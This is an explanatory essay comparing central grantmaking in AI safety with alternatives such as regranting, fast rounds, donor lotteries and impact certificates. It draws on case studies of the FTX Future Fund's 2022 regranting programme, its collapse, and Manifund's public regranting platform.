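# Regranting, impact certificates and other alternatives to central grantmaking in AI safety

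## What central grantmaking is and what the alternatives change

Grantmaking means deciding which people and organisations a donor's money should support, and getting the money to them. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, most grantmaking is central, meaning that the staff or a committee of a foundation or fund decides which grants to make. The largest central funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

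Donors have tried several alternatives. In regranting, a donor gives budgets to regrantors, people outside the funder's staff who each choose which grants to make. Fast funding rounds keep a panel of judges but aim to answer applicants within weeks. In a donor lottery, contributors pool their donations and a draw picks one of them to direct the whole sum, with each person's chance proportional to their contribution. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project's good effects. Certificates are used in retroactive funding, which pays for work after its results are known. A funder who buys certificates to keep rather than resell is called the final buyer.

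Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed impact certificates in 2014. A first donor lottery followed in the winter of 2016–17. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a central fund for small early-stage grants, began in 2017, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave budgets to regrantors in 2022 and ended when the exchange collapsed that November. Manifund, a public platform for regranting, and Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant round, both started in 2023. Lightcone Commons, built by the team behind Lightspeed, opened in July 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced the LTFF that August.

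### The main funders and their size

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who pays for AI safety work, estimates in its 1 November edition what thirteen funders will give in 2026. Coefficient is the largest, at $1 billion. Next are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, at $200 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis, a British foundation that pools many donors' money, are at $100 million each. These five account for about $1.65 billion of a total near $1.85 billion, though the total counts some money twice because one funder often gives through another.

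According to the digest, none of the five takes general applications, though Coefficient runs open calls on set topics and one of its teams accepts proposals outside those topics. Astralis refuses unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered. Somebody with an idea and no contacts therefore has to rely mostly on the smaller funders, where the alternatives operate.

The difference in scale is easiest to see in the completed year 2025.

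| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.76 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Manifund | $5.9 million | 144 projects | $41,000 |

Coefficient moved about 69 times as much money as Manifund, and its average grant was about 43 times as large. The totals and counts come from the compiler and are often best guesses from public information. The means are those totals divided by those counts. Coefficient's public database omits some of its grants. Its individual grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, so the typical grant is probably well below the mean. Its total also combines two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the mean is almost the same, at $1.72 million ($324.3 million over 189 grants).

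Manifund's figure is self-reported. It is also harder to interpret because it counts distinct projects rather than separate gifts, and because it presumably includes $1.75 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sent through its Manifund account in 17 grants. That fund has multiple donors and a staff of about one. Nearly a third of the money that moved through the platform in 2025 may therefore not have involved regrantors. Small grants are also not unique to regranting. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation whose staff run its grant programmes, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 2026, averaging just under $3,000.

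### From application to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages. The process usually begins when a staff member, the grant investigator, identifies a possible grantee and first talks with them. The investigator then makes a short written case for the grant to a few reviewers, including a senior colleague, so that Coefficient asks the grantee for detailed information only if a grant is a real prospect. Coefficient calls this stage "strong interest".

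If the reviewers agree, the full investigation starts. The investigator asks what the grantee wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the grantee would do with grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, but complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. A longer write-up then goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, who often decide on conditional approval within one or two weeks.

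Coefficient generally recommends the grant to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks, formally approves the grant and pays it. In 2024 this step took a median of 22 days for an individual or a US nonprofit, 50 days for a US university and 76 days for a university outside the US. Afterwards the investigator commonly asks for an update every six months, and renewing the grant requires a new investigation.

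The ordinary ranges add up to roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation for an American charity, and four to six for a foreign university. The partners have paid more than 99.5 per cent of the grants that won conditional approval. Conditional approval is therefore in effect the decision, although a grantee has no legal assurance of the money until the partner has finished.

Open calls shorten the start of the grantmaking process. Under Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, researchers first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks and invite strong candidates to write a full proposal. Some senior staff can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval. An older rule, described in Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, let programme officers do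 up to 10 per cent of their grantmaking this way, subject to basic checks. Regranting can be understood as a larger version of this exception, extended to people who are not on the staff.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a borderline case of a central funder. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies most of its money, but SFF recruits outside recommenders for each round, including twelve in 2026. They use the S-process, an allocation method in which evaluators state how much value each further dollar to a project would create and software splits the cost. SFF estimates that a round takes six to eight months.

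Applicants can get money sooner through a speculation grant, which one person makes before the round and SFF then deducts from whatever the round awards. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. An application without a speculation grant has no guarantee of consideration, and over 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.

An applicant can be ineligible because of their legal form, before anyone has judged the project. SFF cannot recommend money for an independent researcher who has no fiscal sponsor, and the researcher must have the sponsorship agreement in place before applying. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives grants for a project that is not itself a charity. The sponsor takes responsibility for seeing that the money serves a charitable purpose and pays the researcher or the project's bills, commonly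 for a fee.

In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the platform's own staff determine whether an individual's work qualifies as charitable and provide the sponsorship. When the LTFF closed, its outgoing managers cited institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work as part of the reason.

### Why donors looked for something else

The most common complaint about central funders is that they are slow, and they partly concede it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, writing as lukeprog (2026), argued that without one more grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. The post was a recruitment notice, so he had an interest in making the claim. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has served as a temporary SFF grantmaker, found the claim puzzling. The people SFF recruits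 look into applications for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. He asked why Coefficient does not do the same if this works, and whether SFF should stop if it does not.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still have a funding gap. It may want money from other funders so as not to depend on Coefficient, or it may have good uses for more money that fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient's staff may also have funded it recently and lack the time to look again, or may have it waiting in a queue. More or faster staff would help only in the last two cases, and a project below the bar needs a funder with a different opinion. He added that he knew of specific information against some SFF grantees, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same choices.

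Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, also questioned the shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which did not look to him like an overload. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if they had funding. That seems right, but nobody in the exchange had an estimate of that number. Central funders may already be trading rigour for speed. Julian Hazell, another Coefficient grantmaker, wrote in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

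Funding can also be delayed when several funders like the same project. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in December 2014, gives the standard example. A charity can use $X, and Alice and Bob would each give the full amount. If Alice learns of Bob's plan, her best option is to give nothing, because the charity will still get $X and she can spend her money elsewhere. The same is true for Bob, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait, which delays the charity's funding. GiveWell's solution was for both to be honest and give $X/2 each.

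GiveWell then had to apply the principle to a donor who planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, but the donor wanted it to raise more. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have ended with about $7.3 million. If GiveWell had made full use of what the donor told it, the total would have been $6.3 million, and the gift would in effect have added nothing. GiveWell set the target midway, at $6.8 million. The compromise is reasonable, but it still gave a donor who wanted SCI to have more a reason to stay silent, since doing so would have raised the total by about another $500,000.

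In AI safety, the problem is called "funder chicken". Manifold's *How to spend 100x more on safety*, notes by a prediction-market company, lists it alongside complaints that grants are slow and restrictive. Ordinary diligence can make it worse. Gertler (2020), in *Open Philanthropy*, highlights one question the foundation's staff ask themselves before making a grant: who else could fund the project, and why don't they? The question is sensible, but when every funder asks it about the same applicant, each may take the others' hesitation as evidence against the project. The S-process and Lightcone Commons address the problem with software that divides a project's cost among the funders who want to support it.

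The remaining complaint is that any one grantmaker sees only some of the fundable projects. Which ones reach them, known as their dealflow, depends on who applies and whom they know. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes passive grantmaking, where the funder judges the proposals that come in, from active grantmaking, where the funder works out what the field lacks and looks for someone to provide it. Passive grantmaking requires every applicant to be good at both spotting a gap and filling it, while active grantmaking relies on a very busy grantmaker happening to know someone suitable.

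Coefficient has been moving towards active grantmaking, and Muehlhauser said it had to close an open call to free up staff for this. He also reported that much of its success in starting new organisations came from founders outside its immediate networks, which is some evidence against the complaint. Still, Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the 2025 money in Manifund's table, so a project its staff overlook or dislike has few other places to seek funding. Supporters of regranting expect people with other contacts to find such projects, and some also expect them to judge projects better.

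### Three questions that sort the alternatives

The schemes differ in who decides what to fund, when the money arrives, and who loses money if a project achieves nothing.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When the money arrives | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central grant | The funder's staff or committee | Before the work, usually after months | The funder |
| Regranting | One regrantor, within a budget | Before the work, sometimes within days | The donor behind the budget |
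| Fast round | Evaluators recruited for the round | Before the work, within weeks | The participating funders |
| Donor lottery | The contributor who wins the draw | Before the work, after the draw | All contributors to the pool |
| Impact certificate | Investors at the start, the final buyer at the end | From investors before the work, from the final buyer after it | Investors, or the founders if nobody invests |

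Regranting and the lottery mainly change who decides. A donor still pays in advance and loses the money if the project fails. Only the certificate moves this risk away from the philanthropist, but it gives the final buyer a harder question. To pay for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project, the buyer must estimate events that nobody observed.

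Speculation grants and the similar "direct grants" on Lightcone Commons do not fit into a single row of the table. One person decides alone and pays immediately, and any money the next round allots to the project first refills that person's budget. If the round allots nothing, the budget stays smaller, so the grantor takes a risk that an ordinary regrantor does not. Habryka also encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices the evaluators later rate highly. This resembles retroactive funding, except that the reward may come before the project has had time to produce results.

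None of the schemes in the table solves funder chicken by itself. Two regrantors can wait for each other as easily as two foundations can, and a rule for sharing costs could be added to almost any of these schemes. The lottery avoids the problem within its own pool because one person directs all the money, but the winner may still wait for funders outside the pool.

The last column also leaves out harm. A project that achieves nothing wastes its backers' money, but one that does damage, for example by spreading dangerous information, mostly harms other people. When more people can each approve grants on their own judgment, it is more likely that one of them will approve a harmful project that the others would refuse. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. At Coefficient, conditional approval by senior staff guards against this. A regrantor who can pay within days has less of that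 protection by design.

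## Delegating budgets to regrantors: the FTX Future Fund in 2022

The FTX Future Fund ran the first large regranting programme to give heavily to AI safety. Manifund, which adopted the model in 2023, credits the fund with pioneering it. The fund opened at the end of February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, so AI safety competed for funding with pandemic preparedness, forecasting and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had made grants at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

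The team planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022, and perhaps $1 billion if it found enough good projects. It used the year to test ways of giving on that scale, including regranting and an open call for applications. The staff also made grants directly, in the usual centralized way, which provides a comparison for both.

### The rules for regrantors

When the FTX Future Fund announced the programme, it had already invited 21 people to try it. Each would work part-time and have about six months to spend a budget of between $250,000 and a few million dollars, after which any unspent money would lapse. The staff ran the experiment because they thought large funders do not always know about the best opportunities.

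The fund wanted regrantors who knew the subject, judged people and projects well, and had contacts that the staff lacked. It favoured people without easy access to money, and it warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. A well-connected person's ideas probably reach a large funder anyway, so giving that person a budget adds less. After the first cohort, anyone could apply through a public form or nominate somebody else.

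In early April the fund expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors and lowered the minimum budget to $100,000. Most budgets were near the bottom of the range. It also created a second role, the grant recommender, for more than 50 people who had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form and expect some deference from the staff. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random, to try both versions and avoid disputes over who got which role.

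To make a regrant, a regrantor found a person or project, often by suggesting the idea, and handled all the discussion with them. The regrantor then sent a recommendation to the fund, where staff screened it for possible harm, conflicts of interest, effects on the surrounding community, and fit with the fund's charitable purpose and tax status. If it passed, the fund paid the grantee. Staff usually finished their review within 72 hours, whereas an ordinary grant to an American charity takes two to four months at Coefficient.

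Regrantors never held the money and could not make grants without staff approval. Staff reviewed grants from a regrantor's budget more lightly, asking mainly whether a grant might do harm and not whether it was the best available use of the money. However, they were less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already commonly supported, since the aim was to find new things to fund.

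The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later gave money to projects the regrantor had seeded, and regrantors whose work impressed the staff could get a larger budget. Paying for volume alone would reward careless spending. The link to later funding counteracts that, but it also gives regrantors a reason to pick projects the staff will like, which conflicts with the scheme's aim of bringing in other people's judgment.

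The fund did not publish the regrantors' names. When a reader of its June update asked for a list arranged by subject, others replied that regrantors would be overwhelmed with requests and that applicants would tailor proposals to one person's known tastes. One mentioned a former grantmaker who had left the work partly because so many people flattered them. But secrecy also favours people who already know a regrantor. Someone in the same discussion noted that the open call had made up for this, but the call closed on 21 March and the fund had no plans to repeat it soon, so someone without contacts in the field then had no obvious way to apply.

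### Grants and sums by June 2022

In June 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) published the fullest account of the results. By then it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The means below are the totals divided by the counts.

| Funding model | Grants | Total | Mean | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | about $380,000 | 15 grants, $5 million |
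| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1 grant, $5 million |

Regrantors made 64 per cent of the grants with 23 per cent of the money. Their share was much larger in AI, where they made 60 of the fund's 76 grants and supplied roughly half of the money. Staff made only one AI grant on their own initiative. Regranting was therefore the main way the fund supported AI work.

The mean does not show how uneven the regrants were in size. Eleven regrants were for $500,000 or more and totaled $23 million, about three-quarters of the total. Another 110 were under $50,000 each and together came to about $2 million.

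The fund had set aside more than $100 million for the six-month trial, but regrantors had used less than a third of it by mid-June. More than half of them had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. The part-time work of finding and vetting projects evidently limited grantmaking more than the budget did, at least for the people the fund had picked. In a similar scheme, a minority of regrantors would probably do most of the work.

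The staff-led total includes $15 million for Longview Philanthropy to spend on its own grantmaking. The staff described this as another experiment in regranting, with an organisation in place of individuals. Without it, staff-led grants came to about $58 million.

### What the regrants paid for

The largest AI regrant went to Ought, a research organisation, which received $5 million to develop Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The safety argument was that people can supervise an AI system better if they can check each step of its reasoning and not only its final answer. Most of the others were far smaller, and they paid for training, prizes and individual researchers:

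- $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students.
- $250,000 in prizes for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling.
- $250,000 for AI Impacts, a research group, to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform people.
- $95,000 to set up Apart Research, which planned to share research ideas and bring new people into AI safety.
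- $37,500 for Thomas Kwa to spend three months on AI safety research.

Across all subjects, more than 30 regrants paid for people to train or change careers, in amounts from $1,450 to $175,000. More than 20 others, of $3,000 to $20,000, let university students spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. These summer grants are too small to be worth months of a central funder's attention, and they are hard to judge because their value depends on what the students do years later.

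The fund also paid for work on other alternatives to central grantmaking. A $215,000 regrant supported an "impact market", in which investors could profit from backing charitable projects that later proved valuable. Another regrant put $1 million into Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company that was experimenting with impact certificates.

An archived copy of the fund's public list, dated 27 July 2022, contains 46 regrants worth about $14.5 million, which is 27 per cent of the number that regrantors had made by mid-June and less than half of the money. The list omits large regrants as well as small grants to individuals, who might have wanted privacy. The staff counted eleven regrants of $500,000 or more by June, but the list has only five, worth $9.5 million, so at least six, worth about $13.5 million, are missing. About 20 of the 46 listed regrants are for AI safety, a third of the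 fund's count of AI regrants. Ought received roughly two-thirds of the money in those 20.

### What the staff thought they had learned

Of its funding models, the team was most excited about regranting. Most regrants went to projects that staff thought they would not otherwise have known about, and they judged these projects about as good as those they found by other means. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar granted as the open call, even though much of that time went into setting up the programme. The screening stopped some harmful or inappropriate proposals, though fewer than staff had feared. They admitted that it might also have stopped some worthwhile proposals whose risk they were unsure of.

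In one of the fund's examples, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. Leach had a job offer from a law firm that would not wait. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it. A central funder that needed a month would probably have been too late, but the fund chose this example, and a single case cannot show how often a few days matter.

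The staff also estimated that about 80 per cent of the money in regrants had gone to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without giving the regrantor special deference. They offered this as evidence that regrantors were not wasting money. A sceptic could equally conclude that regrantors were well paid to find more projects but had little effect on funding decisions. One grant recommender's experience fits this reading fairly well. The fund approved 11 of this person's 21 recommendations but only 32 per cent of the money requested, so the staff seem to have deferred less on larger sums. Unlike regrantors, however, recommenders had no budget, and regrantors probably got more deference.

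The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks for either reading, because it is a share of dollars, not of grants. The eleven largest regrants made up about 74 per cent of the money. The staff could have disagreed with all 110 of the smallest regrants, and with most of the mid-sized ones, and still reached 80 per cent. The team did not report the share by number of grants, which would have been better evidence of whether regrantors and staff had different tastes.

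The comparison of staff time has a similar weakness. One reader asked whether the figures included the hours that regrantors spent, and nobody from the fund answered in the discussion. If the figures left those hours out, part of the saving was work moved from salaried staff to part-time regrantors, whom the fund also paid. The open call, meanwhile, took up a great deal of applicants' time.

The staff were less enthusiastic about that open call. It drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and they funded 4 per cent. They had promised to decide most cases within 14 days and largely managed it, but the work took about twice as long as they had hoped. They thought they could produce more than twice as much value per hour in other ways.

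Borderline applications caused much of the trouble. First reviewers gave a fifth of all applications at least six points out of ten, and the fund accepted 18 per cent of these, which made up about 60 of the 69 successful applications. Another 23 per cent, nearly 400 proposals, scored four or five, and only a handful of grants can have come from them. The staff said they would spend less time on borderline applications if they ran the process again, and these figures support that.

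The open call also failed to attract many founders from outside the field. Most of the promising proposals came from effective altruists or from people already working on the fund's subjects. The team counted this against open calls, but one commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to think of a project and write it up. Another, who already followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, had heard of the fund only in mid-April. The result may be due more to this call being short and little-noticed than to a limit of open calls in general.

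As they had expected, the staff found that their own grants were good and quick to make, but that the approach would not scale up far and other funders would have supported most of the best projects anyway. They reported that most regrants, by contrast, went to projects they would not otherwise have known about, but did not say how many of those projects other funders would have supported. The staff made these judgments about two and a half months after the regranting programme expanded, before most grantees had produced anything, and said it was too early to tell whether the new projects were going well.

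### The collapse of FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November in an open letter, which Fortune (2022) reported the next day. The team wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, and that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had supplied the money.

Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, and that a few days after the resignations it was unclear which awards would still be paid. Grants paid in instalments were especially at risk. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family foundation. ProPublica had received the first instalment in February 2022, but the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024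 were now on hold.

Kahn also found that a published award did not always mean a payment. The fund had announced $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on global problems. Its founder, Max Roser, said it received none of the money because its trustees had turned it down after their own checks. He did not say what they had found.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who take over its affairs can try to repay its creditors by recovering money it gave away earlier. FTX's new management asked recipients to return donations voluntarily. Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* reported that management said it would take those who refused to bankruptcy court and demand interest as well.

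A report by an examiner whom the court appointed in 2024 gives a partial account of what FTX's lawyers recovered from charities. The lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX companies, a much wider group than the Future Fund's grants. Without going to court, they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits, an average of at most $1.4 million each. They had started with the largest gifts and concluded that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they would bring in.

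The same legal staff nonetheless knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding the money back, and they could not tell where the lawyers would draw the line. About two-thirds of the regrants in the June update were for less than $50,000. A student who had spent a summer's grant on rent would have struggled to return it or pay for legal advice.

### Faults of delegation and faults of the donor

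The collapse is weak evidence against regranting, because all three funding models had the same backer. Grants from the open call depended on FTX just as the regrants did, and so did the grants staff chose themselves, which included $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10 million for the vaccine company HelixNano.

Having several donors did not protect the fund against FTX's failure. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* listed three major contributors besides Bankman-Fried: Caroline Ellison, co-chief executive of his trading firm Alameda Research, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, both senior FTX executives. If FTX failed, none of the four would be able to give. More than 100 people made decisions for the programme, but nearly all of its income depended on one business. A prospective grantee who saw only the variety of regrantors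 could easily have missed this.

The danger was foreseeable in general terms. The Centre for Effective Altruism had already told the British charity regulator that losing major donors was a significant risk, which it hoped to manage through better financial forecasting. But forecasting helps little when a donor disappears within a week. A donor can better protect a regranting programme by moving its whole budget to an independent charity before regrantors make any promises. The Future Fund's $100 million evidently lacked this protection, since the team could not honour its existing commitments.

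Paying grants in full at the start would also have protected grantees against broken promises. Neither measure would have removed the risk of having to return money, which arises because the donor's wealth was suspect when the donor gave it away. To address that risk, a programme needs to check the donor, but the fund's checks were on regrantors and grantees.

Delegation probably made the fund's collapse worse for some people. Regrantors had persuaded individuals to leave jobs or start projects, and these people had fewer reserves than an established charity. An established organisation that loses a grant can usually approach another funder, but someone discovered by one anonymous regrantor may have no other contact in the field. The regrantors were not employees of the fund and had no authority to speak for it, so there is little reason to think they knew more about its finances than the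 grantees did.

The regranting programme had shortcomings of its own. Most regrantors were inactive, the pay scheme encouraged them to anticipate the staff's preferences, and outsiders had few ways to reach them because their names were secret. But the scheme found projects that the staff had missed, and the June update records no harmful grant being made. The evidence on harm is weak, since it rests on the staff's own opinion of grants that were mostly a few weeks old.

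Kahn singled out a conflict of interest in the staff-led programme. Longview, which received the $15 million grant, had listed both Beckstead and the philosopher William MacAskill, who advised the fund, among its own advisers. The two men may have had good reason to rate Longview highly, but central control did not prevent apparent conflicts, and the grant was half the size of all the regrants combined.

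The fund planned to review the programme systematically in October 2022 and estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants. Readers of the update suggested ways to make this study rigorous. For instance, the fund had partly randomised who received a budget, so it could have compared the grants from the two groups. FTX failed within weeks of the planned review, and no later assessment of the regrants seems to have appeared.

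An outsider could still trace the outcomes of the 46 listed regrants, but these account for less than half of the money. The list also does not name the regrantor behind each grant, so even someone who followed up on every grant could not tell which regrantors had chosen well.

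## Regranting on a public platform: Manifund since 2023

Unlike the FTX Future Fund, Manifund publishes the regrantor, recipient and amount for every grant and, in most cases, the regrantor's reasons. It started in January 2023 with a website for impact certificates and turned to regranting that May.

According to Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million to 201 projects as of July 2026. The mean grant was about $15,000, compared with $185,000 at the FTX Future Fund, whose regrantors had committed six times as much money in under four months. Manifund's record is therefore good evidence about small regrants but weak evidence about what regrantors would do with large budgets.

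### From a public proposal to a payment

Four regrantors funded AI Digest, a website of interactive explainers about AI, in stages. Sage, the small software organisation that makes it, posted a funding request on Manifund, and three regrantors responded in June 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, seems to have gone first, with $5,000, since the dashboard lists grants from newest to oldest. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, approved the project and added $10,000 from his own regranting budget. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave another $10,000 and wrote that he might well give more later.

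The further money came from Joel Becker, then a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. He gave $20,000 in July, $20,000 in two parts in October, and $32,000 in December. He said he wanted ways to evaluate AI outside the limits of ordinary benchmarks. AI Digest runs one such project, the Agent Village, in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals in public. By the end of the year, regrantors had given $97,000 and other donors on the platform had given about $1,000.

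At Coefficient, an investigator makes the case for the whole grant and senior staff decide on it. On Manifund, each regrantor decided only on their own contribution, and nobody had to judge whether AI Digest was worth $97,000. This made it easy to start funding the project, since the first $5,000 committed no one to the rest. But in June Sage had $25,000 and no way to know how much more would come, which made it hard to plan for hiring.

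A regrantor's commitment is formally a recommendation to Manifund, the registered charity that holds the money. Manifund's staff review every grant before the recipient can withdraw the money, and they check that the recipient is eligible. Charities and individuals are eligible, for-profit companies may be after further checks, and political campaigns and lobbying generally are not. Regrantors usually may not use the money to pay their own salaries. Manifund can veto any grant, though it expects to defer to the regrantor most of the time. When a grant is urgent, the money can reach the recipient's bank account within a week of the recommendation.

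This check resembles the FTX Future Fund's, except that Manifund publishes the result. Publication excludes projects that need confidentiality, and Manifund's rules in March 2025 directed those applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, so researchers whose work is too sensitive to describe in public now have fewer funders to apply to.

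Regrantors publish their reasons partly for other funders. According to Manifund, a yearly review of AI safety research began with an $8,000 regrant from Nanda, and Coefficient paid for the rest after Chen mentioned it online. Regrantors usually give reasons when the sum is large. Of the 25 contributions the dashboard covers for the eight projects that received the most in the 2025 cycle, 19 come with an explanation. The other six total about $65,000, including one of $30,000.

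### The open marketplace beside the programme

Anyone can post a project on Manifund and any donor can fund it, much as on Kickstarter. Regrantors are users whose budgets come from someone else, and their accounts are public. In May 2026, Chen's profile showed a balance of about $4,600, of which $3,200 was committed to pending offers, and any visitor could donate to his budget through the page. Donations to a regrantor's budget can only be used for grants.

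Regrantors find some of the projects they consider on the marketplace. Neuronpedia, a tool for examining the internals of AI models, began as a $2,500 proposal that regrantors noticed on the site. Regrantors' support, in turn, gives posted projects some credibility with small donors. But small donors added little to the eight projects with the largest regrants in the 2025 cycle. Regrantors supplied about $1.11 million of the $1.24 million those projects raised on the platform, and most of the rest went to one project, Lightcone Infrastructure.

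Regrants made up a small part of the $5.9 million that moved through Manifund in 2025. The dashboard lists about $1.14 million in regrants from April to December, roughly a fifth of the year's total, and including those from January to March would raise the share somewhat. Much of the rest came from donors who chose the recipients themselves. Manifund also handles payments for Scott Alexander's ACX Grants, because he found sending the money tedious in his first round. The $5.1 million is therefore a better basis for judging the regranting programme than the platform's yearly total.

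### Trials of other ways to combine donations

When many small donors on an open marketplace like a project, each can hope that the others will pay for it, a problem that regranting avoids. Manifund reports that it has experimented with quadratic funding and dominance assurance contracts, two mechanisms designed for this situation.

Quadratic funding uses a matching pool to reward projects that many people support. If donors give amounts c₁, c₂, … cₙ to a project, the project receives

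F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the pool pays the difference between F and what the donors gave. Suppose two projects each raise $900. Nine people give $100 each to the first, so F is (9 × 10)², or $8,100, and the pool adds $7,200. One person gives $900 to the second, so F is 30², or $900, and the pool adds nothing. If the pool is too small to pay every match in full, the organiser scales all the matches down.

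The square roots correct for free-riding. If S is the sum of the square roots, then F = S², and an extra dollar from donor i raises F by S/√cᵢ, which is more than a dollar whenever anyone else has given. A self-interested donor keeps giving until the last dollar brings them exactly a dollar's worth of benefit, which happens when their benefit from each extra dollar of F equals √cᵢ/S. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so the project grows until one more dollar of funding would be worth exactly a dollar to the donors as a group, which is the efficient size.

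This result assumes that the pool can pay in full, that each donor acts alone, and that donors count only their own benefit. The last assumption fits AI safety donors badly. If each of them already cares about everyone's safety, adding their benefits together counts the same people many times, and the rule pays too much. The rule is also open to fraud, since the person who gave $900 to the second project could have split it among nine accounts and collected the $7,200. Manifund combined quadratic funding with "airdropped" microgrants, small sums placed in people's accounts for them to give away, presumably so that enough people would take part.

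A dominance assurance contract addresses donors' fear that a fundraiser will fail. The organiser sets a target and a deadline, and promises that if pledges fall short, everyone who pledged gets their money back plus a bonus. For example, a project that needs $10,000 might ask ten donors for $1,000 each and offer each pledger $50 if it falls short. A donor who expects someone else to refuse should pledge to earn the $50. A donor who expects the other nine to pledge decides whether the project happens, and should also pledge if it is worth more than $1,000 to them. The organiser risks at most $450, the bonuses due if nine donors pledge and one does not.

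The argument is weaker if the organiser asks more people than the target needs, because a donor who expects enough pledges without their own can still hold back. The contract nevertheless helps with part of the funder chicken problem. If two foundations are each waiting because they doubt the other will pay, they would lose nothing by pledging and might earn the bonus. They would still wait if each expected the other to pay the whole cost.

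Manifund also lists grantmaking by AI among its trials, without describing the method. It has given more detail about asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank its past regrants, after which it used six of the model's top eight as its own list of best grants. Manifund is also considering a database of everyone in AI safety that a language model would search for people who should apply. No results from the quadratic funding, assurance contract or AI grantmaking trials seem to be public, so they show only that such a platform can host these experiments.

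### Choosing the regrantors

Manifund describes choosing who gets a budget as the most important decision it and its donors make. In 2025, it looked for people with taste, meaning a record of spotting good people and projects early, and with the capacity to use a budget, ideally at least five hours a month to talk to grantees and write up grants. It also looked for coverage, meaning regrantors who between them knew different cities, subjects and kinds of organisation. Like the FTX Future Fund, it mostly avoided people who already had easy access to funders.

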